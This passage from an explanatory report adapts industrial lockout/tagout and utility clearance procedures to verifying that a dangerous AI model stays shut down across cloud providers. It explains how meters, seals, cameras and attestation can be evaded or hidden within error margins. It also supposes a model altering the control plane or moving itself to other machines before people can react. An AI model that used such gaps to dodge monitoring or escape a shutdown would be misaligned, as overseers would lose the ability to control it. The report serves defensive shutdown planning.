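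This rule is easy to implement. The developer splits the key to the weights into three parts, all of which are needed to unlock them. It gives one part to the regulator, one to the auditor and a copy of the third to each provider. At each data centre, the box holding the breaker keys has three padlocks, one each for the regulator, the auditor and the provider that owns the building.

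## Checking that the compute is off and stays off

Three padlocks on a key box show that a regulator, an auditor and a provider agreed to keep the racks isolated, but the racks may still have power. Someone may have opened the wrong breaker, or a rack may have a second supply that nobody listed. On a press, two tests catch such mistakes before anyone reaches into the machine.

### The start test and the voltage test

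The fitter first tries to start the press with its ordinary controls. An electrician then uses a voltmeter to test the parts that people will touch. The Washington Administrative Code, Washington State's rulebook, sets out this sequence for electrical work. The voltage test also has to cover stray voltage, because a nearby live cable can induce a voltage in a disconnected one, and power can flow backwards into a circuit from another source (backfeed).

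A voltmeter with a flat battery may read zero on a live wire. Electricians therefore test the meter on a source they know is live, then on the circuit they have shut off, then on the live source again in case the meter failed in between. According to the trade magazine Reliable Plant, OSHA requires this "live-dead-live" test above 600 volts, and the industry standard NFPA 70E has required it from 50 volts since its 2009 edition. A contributor to the magazine recalls testing a circuit only as good practice, certain that it was dead, and seeing the detector light up. Someone had added an alternate circuit that nobody working there knew about or remembered.

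Unlike the start attempt, the voltmeter reading does not depend on the press's control circuit. This suggests a rule for AI that at least one check must not depend on the system that carried the stop command. A dashboard showing zero replicas gets its figure from the control plane. If the control plane has lost contact with a server, the server may keep computing while the dashboard shows zero. If an intruder or the model itself has altered the control plane, the figure can't be trusted. A meter on a rack's power cable would still show the current.

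The provider could also misreport its own meter readings to an outsider. The outsider should own the meter, or at least test it on a source known to be live before trusting it.

The table lists eight possible checks, with the access each one requires and how ready it is.

| Check | Access an outsider needs | Readiness for a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted restart | A seat beside the staff who type the commands | Usable now |
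| Power metering | Meters at each rack, or at least on the building's supply | Usable now for totals; identifying the type of work is at the laboratory stage |
| Thermal imaging | A walk through the machine room, or a view of the building | Usable now |
| Network monitoring | Devices on every outside link | Usable now for counting traffic; matching traffic to declared work needs development |
| Cameras | The outsider's own cameras facing racks and doors | Usable now |
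| Tamper-evident seals | Visits to attach and examine them | Usable now |
| Chip attestation | A connection to chips that are switched on | Partly available; weak against an owner who attacks the chip |
| On-site inspection | Escorted movement through the whole building | Usable now, but takes many hours of skilled work |

### Trying to restart the model

The closest equivalent to pressing a machine's start button is trying every restart path in the inventory, which in the example means 21 paths at the three providers and nine stored copies of the weights. Using the real model would be reckless because the attempt might succeed, and nobody can move the public out of the way first, as a fitter clears people away from a press. The tester should instead use a small, harmless program that requests the same chips with the same credentials and does nothing except record the time. For each copy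 of the weights, the tester can try to read the first few bytes from storage, and access should be denied.

The stand-in may fail to start for a reason other than the lock, such as a mistyped password or a shortage of free chips. To rule this out, the tester can run it on an unlocked machine, then try it on the locked racks, then run it on the unlocked machine again. If only the middle attempt fails, the lock is the likely cause. The tester should also confirm the failure at the rack, since the command to start the stand-in went through the control plane.

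This check takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about the model. It misses any restart path that nobody listed, and any restart that comes later, such as AWS's automatic restart of a stopped database after seven days. The tester should therefore repeat it after each time limit in the inventory has passed. A failed restart also does not rule out a replica that never stopped, so the tester needs a way to find computing that is still running.

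### Power metering

Chips draw current while they compute, and software can't change that. If each of provider A's 12,000 chips accounts for 1.4 kW at full load, the site's servers draw 16.8 MW. (The 2 kW per chip in the earlier plan included cooling.) When the chips stop, that load should disappear, and even a crude meter would show the drop. Metering can therefore confirm that a large training run has ended.

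It is much worse at excluding a small running copy. Suppose the meter's error is 1 per cent of its full range:

0.01 × 16.8 MW = 168 kW

An eight-chip server draws 11.2 kW, so fifteen servers could run within the error. Each replica in the example uses two servers, so the operator could hide seven replicas, or fifteen if it compressed the weights to fit each replica on one server.

Meters on each of the 150 racks could reveal a single running server that one site meter would miss. A rack of 80 chips draws 112 kW, and a 1 per cent error on that is 1.1 kW, about a tenth of what one server draws. A meter on the building's supply would do worse than the site meter, because other customers still draw 76 MW. A 1 per cent error on their load is 760 kW, enough to run 47 servers with their cooling, and their demand may vary by more than that from one minute to the next.

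*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting electricity meters, inside tamper-evident packaging, on the units that distribute power to each server. It adds that inspectors may need to check for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Before the shutdown, the outsider can also test the meter by having staff switch one server off and on. If the reading doesn't change by about 11 kW, the meter can't be used to rule out a running copy of the model.

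#### Why idle chips are a problem

A provider might prefer to leave the chips idle instead of cutting their power. Idle chips still draw power, and the amount varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Over 12,000 chips, that 33-watt gap comes to 400 kW, more than twice the metering error in the example.

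Their formula gives a limit on what a cheater could hide in the gap. After an allowance for meter error, the range of idle power is 41.2 watts. The cheapest hidden operation they measured cost at least 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The most that could run unnoticed is then

41.2 W ÷ 0.51 pJ ≈ 81 trillion operations a second

This is about 26 per cent of the 312 trillion operations a second at which Nvidia rates the chip in a common 16-bit number format. It is an upper bound because it assumes the cheater gets every choice right at once. Opening the breaker eliminates idle power and any dispute over it, which is a strong reason to cut the supply.

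Renting the chips to other customers during the pause weakens metering further. Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case for a busy chip, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule they constructed to test the limit hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions they considered, the limit fell from 1.16 to 0.059. If that limit held across provider A, hidden work could still equal the work of about 700 chips.

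#### Reading the type of work from the current

A chip's current also varies with what it is computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Software learned the pattern of the permitted work (inference and idling) and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

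In the same experiment, one monitor failed without any sign of trouble. Kimpson left idling out of the examples the software learned from, but included it in the recordings that set the alarm threshold. The software scored idling as highly unusual, which raised the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

Kimpson's remedy is to test the monitor as electricians test a voltmeter, by having the verifier run some known training and check that the alarm sounds. In this test, the working monitor flagged all of the openly run training and the blind one flagged 0.17 per cent. However, the known training has to resemble what someone might hide. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely but still flagged more than 99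 per cent of openly run training. An operator could cause this failure deliberately by training while the verifier records the samples that set the threshold, so the verifier has to supervise the recording.

These results come from one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson summarises two other tests from 2026 that identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but in one of them detection fell as low as 43 per cent against a disguise its software had not learned. For a whole building, the team's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated readings in which training produces a regular rhythm and inference does not. A meter that relies on this rhythm may expose a hidden training run, but it would miss a copy of the model that is only answering requests.

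### Heat and network traffic

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Once the racks have cooled, an inspector with a thermal camera can walk along all 150 racks and spot a single running server, which gives off as much heat as four or five domestic fan heaters. A running server gives off this heat wherever its power comes from, so the check can catch a hidden supply that bypasses the meters. Where water cools the chips, much of the heat leaves through the pipes, so the inspector should measure the water's temperature on the way in and out.

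Thermal imaging from outside is useful mainly when the whole building is off. Scher and Thiergart suggest it as one way to check that an operator has unplugged a data centre. They expect infrared satellite images to be usable within a year of a decision to use them, though they have low confidence in most of their estimates of this kind. At provider A, the other customers' 76 MW would keep the building warm whether or not a few of the model's servers were running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliably finding a data centre by satellite at about 10 MW, and provider C's chips draw only 8 MW, including cooling.

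Network monitoring works best after staff have cut every link, because any traffic is then a reason to investigate. The monitor doesn't need to read or decrypt it. If some links stay open for other customers, the size of a transfer matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte. Copying that much over a 10-gigabit link takes at least 13 minutes and should stand out in a record of traffic, unless someone spreads it over weeks. A page of text from the model is only a few kilobytes and would go unnoticed among the other customers' data.

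More detailed monitoring is still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, so that a verifier can later compare them with what the owner declared. It does not address chips that the owner never declared. Baker and colleagues add that devices that can read all traffic between chips would require changes to hardware next to the chips, and would be useful only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. No network monitor can detect a model that works offline on data already in the room.

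### Cameras and seals

Cameras can show someone closing a breaker or carrying out a server, though not what a chip is computing. Data centres already have security cameras, but Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident ones and having inspectors check the recordings on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities. In the example, the cameras should cover the breakers, the rack doors, the box of keys and every exit. Other customers may object to cameras near their machines, which is one more reason to move those machines out of the row first.

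A tamper-evident seal is a numbered tag that nobody can open and refasten without leaving a mark. Staff can put one on each breaker, rack door and blocked network socket. The seal doesn't hold anything shut against force, so in lockout/tagout terms it is closer to a tag than a lock, but it preserves evidence of tampering until the next visit.

The inspector has to check every seal on Provider A's breakers. There are about 300, so this takes five hours at a minute each. Closing just one breaker restores power to 80 chips, enough for five replicas. If only one seal is broken, an inspector who examines 30 at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Random sampling, which inspectors often use to save time, is adequate for detecting the loss of a large share of the chips, but not for finding one live rack.

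### Asking the chips themselves

In attestation, a verifier sends a chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

Attestation can't prove that a chip is off. A chip without power can't sign anything, but a verifier would also receive nothing from a running chip whose owner has blocked its messages. Attestation is more useful just before the shutdown, when each chip can confirm its identity for the list of serial numbers. It is also more useful during a pause in which the provider rents the chips to others, because the chips could attest that they are running the new customers' software.

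Attestation is good evidence that a provider hasn't made an honest mistake but poor evidence that it isn't cheating, because the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's security. Baker and colleagues say such security features have a mixed record at best. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. They doubt that current AI chips would withstand attacks by an owner with physical access, and replacing millions of chips to fix a design flaw would be very expensive.

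### Inspectors on site

An inspector in the building can repeat the electrician's test. At each rack, the inspector proves a voltage tester on a live source, tests both supplies, and proves the tester again. At two minutes per supply, testing 300 supplies takes one person ten hours. The inspector also looks for batteries inside the racks, cables under the floor, and servers whose serial numbers don't match the list. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, in which inspectors compare a building with its design drawings to check for hidden rooms.

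The operator can make the inspector's job easier by taking equipment apart. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so chips stacked on a table are visibly out of use, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Nobody would unrack 12,000 chips for a 30-day pause, but removing the cables that link the servers would take less work and still help the inspector.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose strictest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Checking a shutdown requires less, because the inspector only has to establish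 that nothing is running, while an audit has to establish what working chips are doing.

Inspectors also learn a lot about the provider's business. Escorts and agreed routes can limit what they see, as they do at nuclear sites, and inspectors can test a breaker without reading code or weights.

Staff may know things that no instrument would reveal, such as whether someone copied the weights the week before. Baker and colleagues propose confidential interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. They argue that a large secret project needs many people to keep quiet, and they count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. That argument is weaker for a restart because two technicians could restart a rack, so interviews should only supplement the physical checks.

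### A check on the day and a watch for the month

A successful inspection shows only that the racks had no power while the inspector was there. Someone could close a breaker a minute after the inspector leaves, and five replicas could soon be running. A 30-day pause therefore needs a thorough check at the start and some way to check that the racks stay off between visits.

Surprise visits alone leave long gaps. If an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of arriving on any given day, a secret run lasting three days escapes detection with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent. A power meter that records every minute would detect the same run even with no inspector present. Visits are still necessary to check that the meter works and that no current bypasses it.

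On the first day at provider A, the staff could try the stand-in program on each restart path while an auditor watches. The auditor would test both supplies at all 150 racks, seal the 300 breakers and set up cameras and rack meters. During the month, the meters and cameras would run continuously, and the auditor would make several unannounced visits, each time examining every seal and testing the meters. If the meters clamp around the cable, the auditor can test them without closing a breaker by passing a wire with a known current through the clamp. The other two providers need the same checks on the same day, so that nobody can move servers from one site to another between inspections.

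Simple alarms work better here than complex ones. At the rate of one alarm every 8.8 hours in Kimpson's experiment, 12,000 separate monitors would raise about 1,360 alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the estimate rests on one alarm, but nobody could investigate close to 1,360 an hour. A rack that has been shut down needs only a fixed limit, such as an alarm if the reading rises above 2 kW.

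A gap in the record must count as a failure. If a camera stops for a night or a seal breaks by accident, the auditor can no longer tell whether the affected racks stayed off and has to repeat the full check on them. The repeat will show whether the racks have power now, but not whether they ran during the gap.

### What happened at North Korea's frozen reactor

Parties that distrust each other have used seals, cameras and inspectors to keep a facility off. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for help with nuclear power plants of a different design. According to the IAEA, its inspectors were continuously present at Nyongbyon from that November. The freeze covered a small reactor, a laboratory that could extract plutonium from its fuel, a fuel factory and two unfinished power plants.

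According to an account by IAEA staff, the inspectors worked in pairs on missions of about two weeks. They normally told the North Koreans the evening before which facilities they would visit, but they could carry out surprise inspections within an hour. Fifteen cameras recorded around the clock, and metal seals closed off equipment and nuclear material. All of this closely matches the arrangement for provider A.

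The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium, and the international consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil under the 1994 deal suspended deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze, and the IAEA's director general urged it the same day not to remove or impede the seals and cameras. North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left with the broken seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras. According to a SpaceWar timeline, North Korea had also removed the seals from some 8,000 spent fuel rods, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

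The monitoring let inspectors see the freeze end as it happened, and other governments knew within days. But seals and cameras could not stop North Korea from restarting, and once the inspectors had gone the IAEA had no monitoring left at the site. The arrangement also covered only the facilities on the list, which did not include the reported uranium programme. The IAEA concluded that it had never had a complete picture of North Korea's nuclear activities. This was partly because North Korea had unloaded the reactor's fuel in May 1994, before the freeze, in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's history. Similarly, if a developer wiped its storage logs before the first inspection, nobody could establish where the weights had gone.

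The largest difference is time. After the expulsion, North Korea still had to extract plutonium and build a device, which gave other governments months or years to react. Provider A could have a rack serving the model again within an hour of cutting a seal, so a recording that inspectors collect every fortnight would arrive too late. Baker and colleagues prefer inspectors to read their instruments on site, because a device that transmits data could also be used to spy on the owner. A possible compromise is for each rack meter to send one short signed message a minute, indicating only whether power is above or below the limit.

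An owner could block that message, just as North Korea turned the cameras to the wall. The parties should therefore agree beforehand how to interpret a missing message. For example, the shutdown agreement could provide that if a provider excludes the inspectors, or if a meter sends no data for more than 15 minutes without an explanation that the auditor can check, everyone else will treat the racks as running. The regulator could then ask a court to order the building's network links cut, without first having to prove that the model is back on.

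## When the workload can move to another provider

A court order that cuts one building's network links stops the model from reaching anyone from that building, but it doesn't affect a copy running elsewhere. Lockout/tagout fits AI least well in this situation. A fitter locks out one particular press and is in no more danger if an identical one is running across the street. But a developer that shuts down a dangerous model wants to stop a function, which any machine with suitable chips and a copy of the weights can perform.

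How serious this is depends on who controls the other machines. If the developer's providers all cooperate, the problem is mostly organisational. If a provider is abroad or unwilling, someone has to persuade or compel it. There may also be copies that nobody has listed, including copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Power lines with more than one source

Electricity companies have a similar problem. A local power line used to have one source, the utility's substation. Now the homes along it may have solar panels, batteries or petrol generators, and any of these can feed power back into a line that the utility has switched off. The transformer outside a house lowers the line's voltage for household use, but it also works in reverse. With a typical ratio of 30 to 1, it turns 240 volts from a badly connected generator into 7,200 volts on the line. A worker repairing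 the line may be miles away and not know that the generator exists.

OSHA has a separate rule for this work, 29 CFR 1910.269. It relies on a clearance, which is permission to treat a particular section of line as de-energised while working on it.

1. One member of the crew takes charge of the clearance and asks the system operator, who controls the switches, to de-energise the section.
2. The employer makes sure that every switch or connection through which a known source could feed the section is open. It disables each one if the design allows, and tags it.
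3. The employer disables any automatic or remote control that could close those switches again, and tags it at the point of control.
4. Once the system operator has given the clearance, the crew tests the line with a voltage detector.
5. The crew grounds the line.

The crew must treat the line as live until the required procedure is complete, even if someone has switched it off.

The second step covers only known sources. The voltage test can reveal an unknown source that is feeding the line at that moment, and grounding protects the crew if one starts later. To ground a line, the crew connects its wires to one another and to the earth with heavy cables. If the utility then switches the line on by mistake, a very large current flows through the cables and trips the protective equipment. A small generator can't maintain a dangerous voltage across this short circuit. OSHA requires cables that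 can carry the largest possible fault current until the equipment trips, and the crew must place them so that no worker is exposed to a dangerous voltage difference.

When several crews work on the same line, they can either share one person in charge or each hold their own clearance and coordinate. Nobody may restore power at any disconnection point until every crew has released its clearance, all grounds have been removed, everyone is clear of the line, and the tags at that point have been removed.

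Many utilities also want a switch beside a customer's solar panels that a line worker can open, check is open, and padlock. IEEE 1547, the main US technical standard for connecting small generators to the grid, requires this switch where the utility's practices call for one. Many utilities waive it for small home systems. The switch is an ordinary isolation point, so it helps only if the crew knows the house has solar panels.

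The anti-islanding rule in IEEE 1547 does not depend on what the crew knows. When the utility's supply fails, solar panels could in principle keep a street powered as an electrical island. Under the 2018 edition, each generator must detect an unintended island and stop feeding it within two seconds. The inverter, which converts the panels' output into the kind of current the grid uses, can detect an island by repeatedly trying to shift the frequency up or down. This has almost no effect on a working grid, but on an island the frequency drifts out of range and the inverter shuts off. By default, it reconnects only after the grid's voltage and frequency have been normal for five minutes.

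A portable generator plugged into a wall socket normally has no such protection, which is one reason crews still test and ground a line after every known source is disconnected.

### What would do the same for AI

A workload could be designed to stop unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run, much like a generator with anti-islanding. The program that serves the model could request a signed authorisation every ten minutes and shut down if none arrived. The issuer could then stop all 1,500 replicas by no longer signing, even if it didn't know where they were or failover software had moved some to another provider.

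Unlike lockout/tagout, which keeps equipment off, cloud software often keeps workloads running. When Kubernetes loses contact with a server, the programs on that server usually keep running, and after five minutes by default, Kubernetes starts replacements on other servers.

Anti-islanding is dependable partly because manufacturers build it into the inverter, laboratories test it, and utilities can refuse to connect an inverter without it. Homeowners also gain little by removing it. A renewal check in software is much easier to avoid, because anyone who has the weights can load them with a program without the check. Chip licences would move the check into hardware, but they are still a proposal.

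The length of each authorisation is also a compromise. A stray copy can run for up to a day if the authorisation lasts a day, but if it lasts only ten minutes, a brief fault at the issuer could stop the model at every hospital that uses it. There is a similar conflict in the 2018 standard, which also requires generators to stay connected through short voltage dips because thousands of them shutting off together could destabilise the grid.

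No measure available today is equivalent to grounding a power line. An equivalent would have to make the model fail wherever anyone tried to start it, including in places nobody had listed. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key comes closest, but it does nothing to unencrypted copies. Hospitals and utilities could also protect themselves locally by blocking an agent's connections wherever they come from, much as a crew grounds the stretch of line it is working on. To do that, they would have to recognise the agent after it had changed its address and accounts.

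OSHA allows crews to work without grounds if installing them is impracticable or would be more dangerous. The employer must then establish that the line cannot contact another energised source and that nearby lines are not inducing a voltage in it. A developer could hardly establish the equivalent for a model whose weights may have leaked. An auditor who has tested all three providers should therefore certify only that the model was off at those providers on the dates tested, since the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that "the model is off".

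### One lockout for three providers

Cooperating providers could treat the shutdown as a single clearance. One person at the developer would be in charge, and a neutral body would take the system operator's role. That body would record what each provider had isolated and would not mark the shutdown complete until all three had reported and an auditor had checked them. The table lists what the providers would need.

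| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common workload identifier | Each provider's own account and job numbers, and fingerprints of files | A number that all providers recognise and that also covers altered versions |
| Customer checks | Checks on payment and against sanctions lists | A check on whether a new customer's workload is under lockout elsewhere |
| Status register | Shared lists in other fields, such as revoked security certificates for websites | A register for AI workloads and a body to run it |
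| Simultaneous action | Emergency contacts, and joint police operations against criminal networks | Agreed authority and a rehearsed plan |

Two providers can recognize the same weights by comparing cryptographic hashes, short numbers that software calculates from a file. Technology companies already share hashes of known child-abuse images and terrorist videos so that each can find them on its own service. Some of those systems can still match an image after small changes, but an ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single number in the weights or encrypts the file. The developer would therefore have to declare the workload under a shared ID number when it rents the chips, and list the accounts, programs and hashes that belong to it. This would prevent honest mistakes, such as a provider restarting a model that its sales staff didn't know was under lockout, but it would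 do little against a thief who declares a different workload.

If providers checked only customers who rent at least 1,000 chips, someone with 992 could run 62 replicas of the model. Lowering the threshold to 16 chips would catch a single replica, but providers would also have to question many ordinary businesses and university laboratories. A customer could still evade the check by renting eight chips from each of two providers, or by giving a false answer.

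The register could simply show, for each workload, whether the model is running, stopping, isolated or released, who isolated it, and when someone last verified the isolation. Providers would check it before starting a declared workload. They would also need to agree what to do when the register is unavailable. The safe rule for a workload already under lockout is to leave it off. A forged entry could shut down a model that hospitals use, so adding a workload to the register should require signatures from more than one body, except for a short emergency hold.

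The best precedents for simultaneous action are police operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind the Emotet botnet in a coordinated operation. They later used the network to send the infected computers an update that removed the malware. The operation succeeded, but Emotet returned that November after criminals used another botnet to rebuild it. The police had taken the known machines, but the software still existed and some of the people who could run it were still free.

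### Competition, privacy and jurisdiction

Competition law is an obstacle because cloud providers compete with one another, and some also sell their own AI models. If three of them agreed among themselves to cut off a developer, it could look like an illegal boycott. The developer can remove most of this risk by asking for the shutdown itself, or by agreeing to its terms when it signs the rental contracts. If someone else is running stolen weights, the providers would probably want a government order, or a law defining when they may act together.

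Privacy is easier to handle if the providers share little. The register needs a workload number and a status, not a customer's files or conversations. Investigators looking for an undeclared copy would want much more, such as who rented chips last week and what they ran. US law limits when a provider may disclose the contents of customers' files without a legal order, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. European data-protection law adds conditions when the records identify people. Customers can also encrypt their work, so a provider may be unable to inspect it.

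Jurisdiction is the hardest of the three to fix in advance. A US court can order a provider to shut down racks in Virginia, but it has much less power over a company whose staff, buildings and money are all abroad. Formal requests for legal assistance between countries often take months.

### How fast a copy can move

Copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds).

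The table repeats the calculation for other links and for weights compressed to a quarter of their size. The slowest speed is a typical upload speed for consumers, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI.

| Link speed | One terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits a second | 37 hours | 9 hours |
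| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |

Real transfers are somewhat slower, and the recipient still has to rent chips and load the weights onto them. If renting and loading take ten minutes, the whole move takes about 23 minutes for the uncompressed model over the 10-gigabit link. A court order would take at least hours, and more likely days. Even OpenAI's 30-minute limit for identifying a false alarm could be too long.

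Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. They do not expect a power cut to stop an agent that can relocate before people have detected it and issued an order. The time available to stop a move therefore has to include the time taken to detect it. If a move takes 23 minutes, for example, staff might have ten minutes to notice it, eight to decide and five to cut the power.

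All three providers in the example already store the weights, so failover software can move the workload without transferring them and needs only free chips. The workload has more time to move if the providers respond at different speeds. Suppose they receive the same order, but provider A acts after 5 minutes, B after 20 and C after 60. Provider C can still run the workload for 55 minutes after A stops, which is long enough to send the weights to a fourth provider four times.

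The providers should therefore block outbound copying and new rentals first, since they can do both remotely, and then stop the replicas at an agreed minute. The developer can also gain time by limiting, before any emergency, how fast data can leave the places that store the weights. At 100 megabits a second, a terabyte takes 22 hours to copy and the compressed version takes five to six. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in 2025. But the limit also slows the developer's own transfers, so sending a new version of the model to another provider would take most of a day. The limit must be on equipment that the model and its agents cannot reconfigure.

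Someone who moved the weights to another provider would still need chips to run them. Recreating the whole service would take another 24,000 chips, which few companies could supply at short notice, but running one replica takes only 16. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, one replica costs $768 a day, which a small company or a criminal group could afford.

A shutdown at the known providers can therefore remove nearly all of the model's capacity, even if it can't remove every copy. This may be enough when the danger comes from the number of people using the model, but not when a few agents can do serious damage.

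### Providers who refuse or are out of reach

A provider may refuse for commercial reasons or because it doubts the evidence. If it is abroad, one government has to convince another before anyone can compel the provider to act. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played a committee of senior national-security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, proper attribution of the attack emerged as a key need in shaping an international response. A foreign government will find it hard to act on a request to shut down a data centre if the request doesn't identify the machines or explain why they are responsible, and the request may look like an attempt to harm a competitor.

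The developer has more influence before it hands over the weights. It can insist on a shutdown clause in the rental contract and avoid storing the weights in a country where the clause would be hard to enforce. Once a foreign provider has a copy and refuses to cooperate, the remaining options are diplomacy and blocking traffic at the network's borders. Blocking also cuts off the provider's other customers, and an agent can get around it by routing its connections through a third country.

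Outsiders also have to find the machines. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what owners have declared from checking that nothing undeclared exists. To rule out undeclared activity, states would have to account for how every known data centre is used and establish that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do this, partly through intelligence agencies. But their study covers only work on thousands of chips over several months, a far larger scale than a single replica running on 16 chips for a weekend.

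### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer lock them out. It can ask the websites hosting the file to remove it, but removal only prevents new downloads from those sites and leaves existing copies in place. Often the developer can't withdraw legal permission either. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants perpetual, irrevocable rights to people who follow its terms, with a narrow exception for some patent disputes.

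Providers could still agree not to host a dangerous open-weight model, which would reduce its capacity and make it less convenient to use. But the people most likely to cause harm are also the most likely to rename the file, alter it slightly or run it on their own chips. So defenders would have to do more to protect possible targets, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model can exploit.

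Stolen copies of a closed model are as hard to recall as copies of an open one, though there may be fewer of them, because the thief has a reason to keep the file secret and the developer has a legal claim against anyone who uses it. People who download an open model have no need to hide it. The developer of an open model should therefore test it before publishing, because it can't keep a complete list of the copies afterward.

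### Training without a single site

Training used to be easier to find than inference because its chips had to sit close together and exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites and communities that train a model together over the internet.

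Large companies can already split a training run between distant data centres. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and the run kept more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Someone shutting down such a run would have to isolate a dozen sites instead of one, but one company could still list them all.

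Training over the public internet is more awkward. As of June, the largest known run of this kind had produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes in heavily compressed form, and started again from the combined result.

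Anyone could join the run without approval, and a system of rewards encouraged newcomers to replace those who left. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips, as many as two of the racks in the example. Shutting down one participant would barely have slowed the run, and every other participant would still have had a complete copy of the model.

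The run did rely on some central components. Participants exchanged their changes through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which to include. Blocking either would probably have interrupted training until the participants found a replacement, but it would not have recalled the model. Lidin and colleagues have released the final weights and intermediate checkpoints under an Apache licence.

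Another run in 2026 split the model itself into seven stages. Each contributor held only one stage, so none had the full weights. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run maintained its speed throughout. It produced 63 per cent as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional data-centre run.

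A model that exists only in pieces might be easier to keep off, because it cannot run if everyone holding any one of its seven stages refuses to take part. But the company behind the run, Pluralis Research, hosted services that saved checkpoints, so any assurance that the model will stay off would have to cover those services too. Pluralis also controlled the Authorizer, a single program that admitted every new machine. If Pluralis had closed it, the run would probably have dwindled, because machines were leaving about 15 times a day.

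Neither run was close to the frontier. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

for Covenant-72B and about 2.6 × 10²² for the Agora run. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models had used. Covenant-72B falls within that range. In the tests that Lidin and colleagues report, it performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

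The gap between decentralised and frontier training may narrow. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before the end of the decade, mainly because such projects would struggle to gather enough chips. It estimates that today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on the size of past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network. It also warns that these projects limit which models governments can control by regulating large data centres.

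For now, a lockout of large data centres can stop the most powerful training runs, but not every copy of a finished model.

### RAND's assessment of global measures

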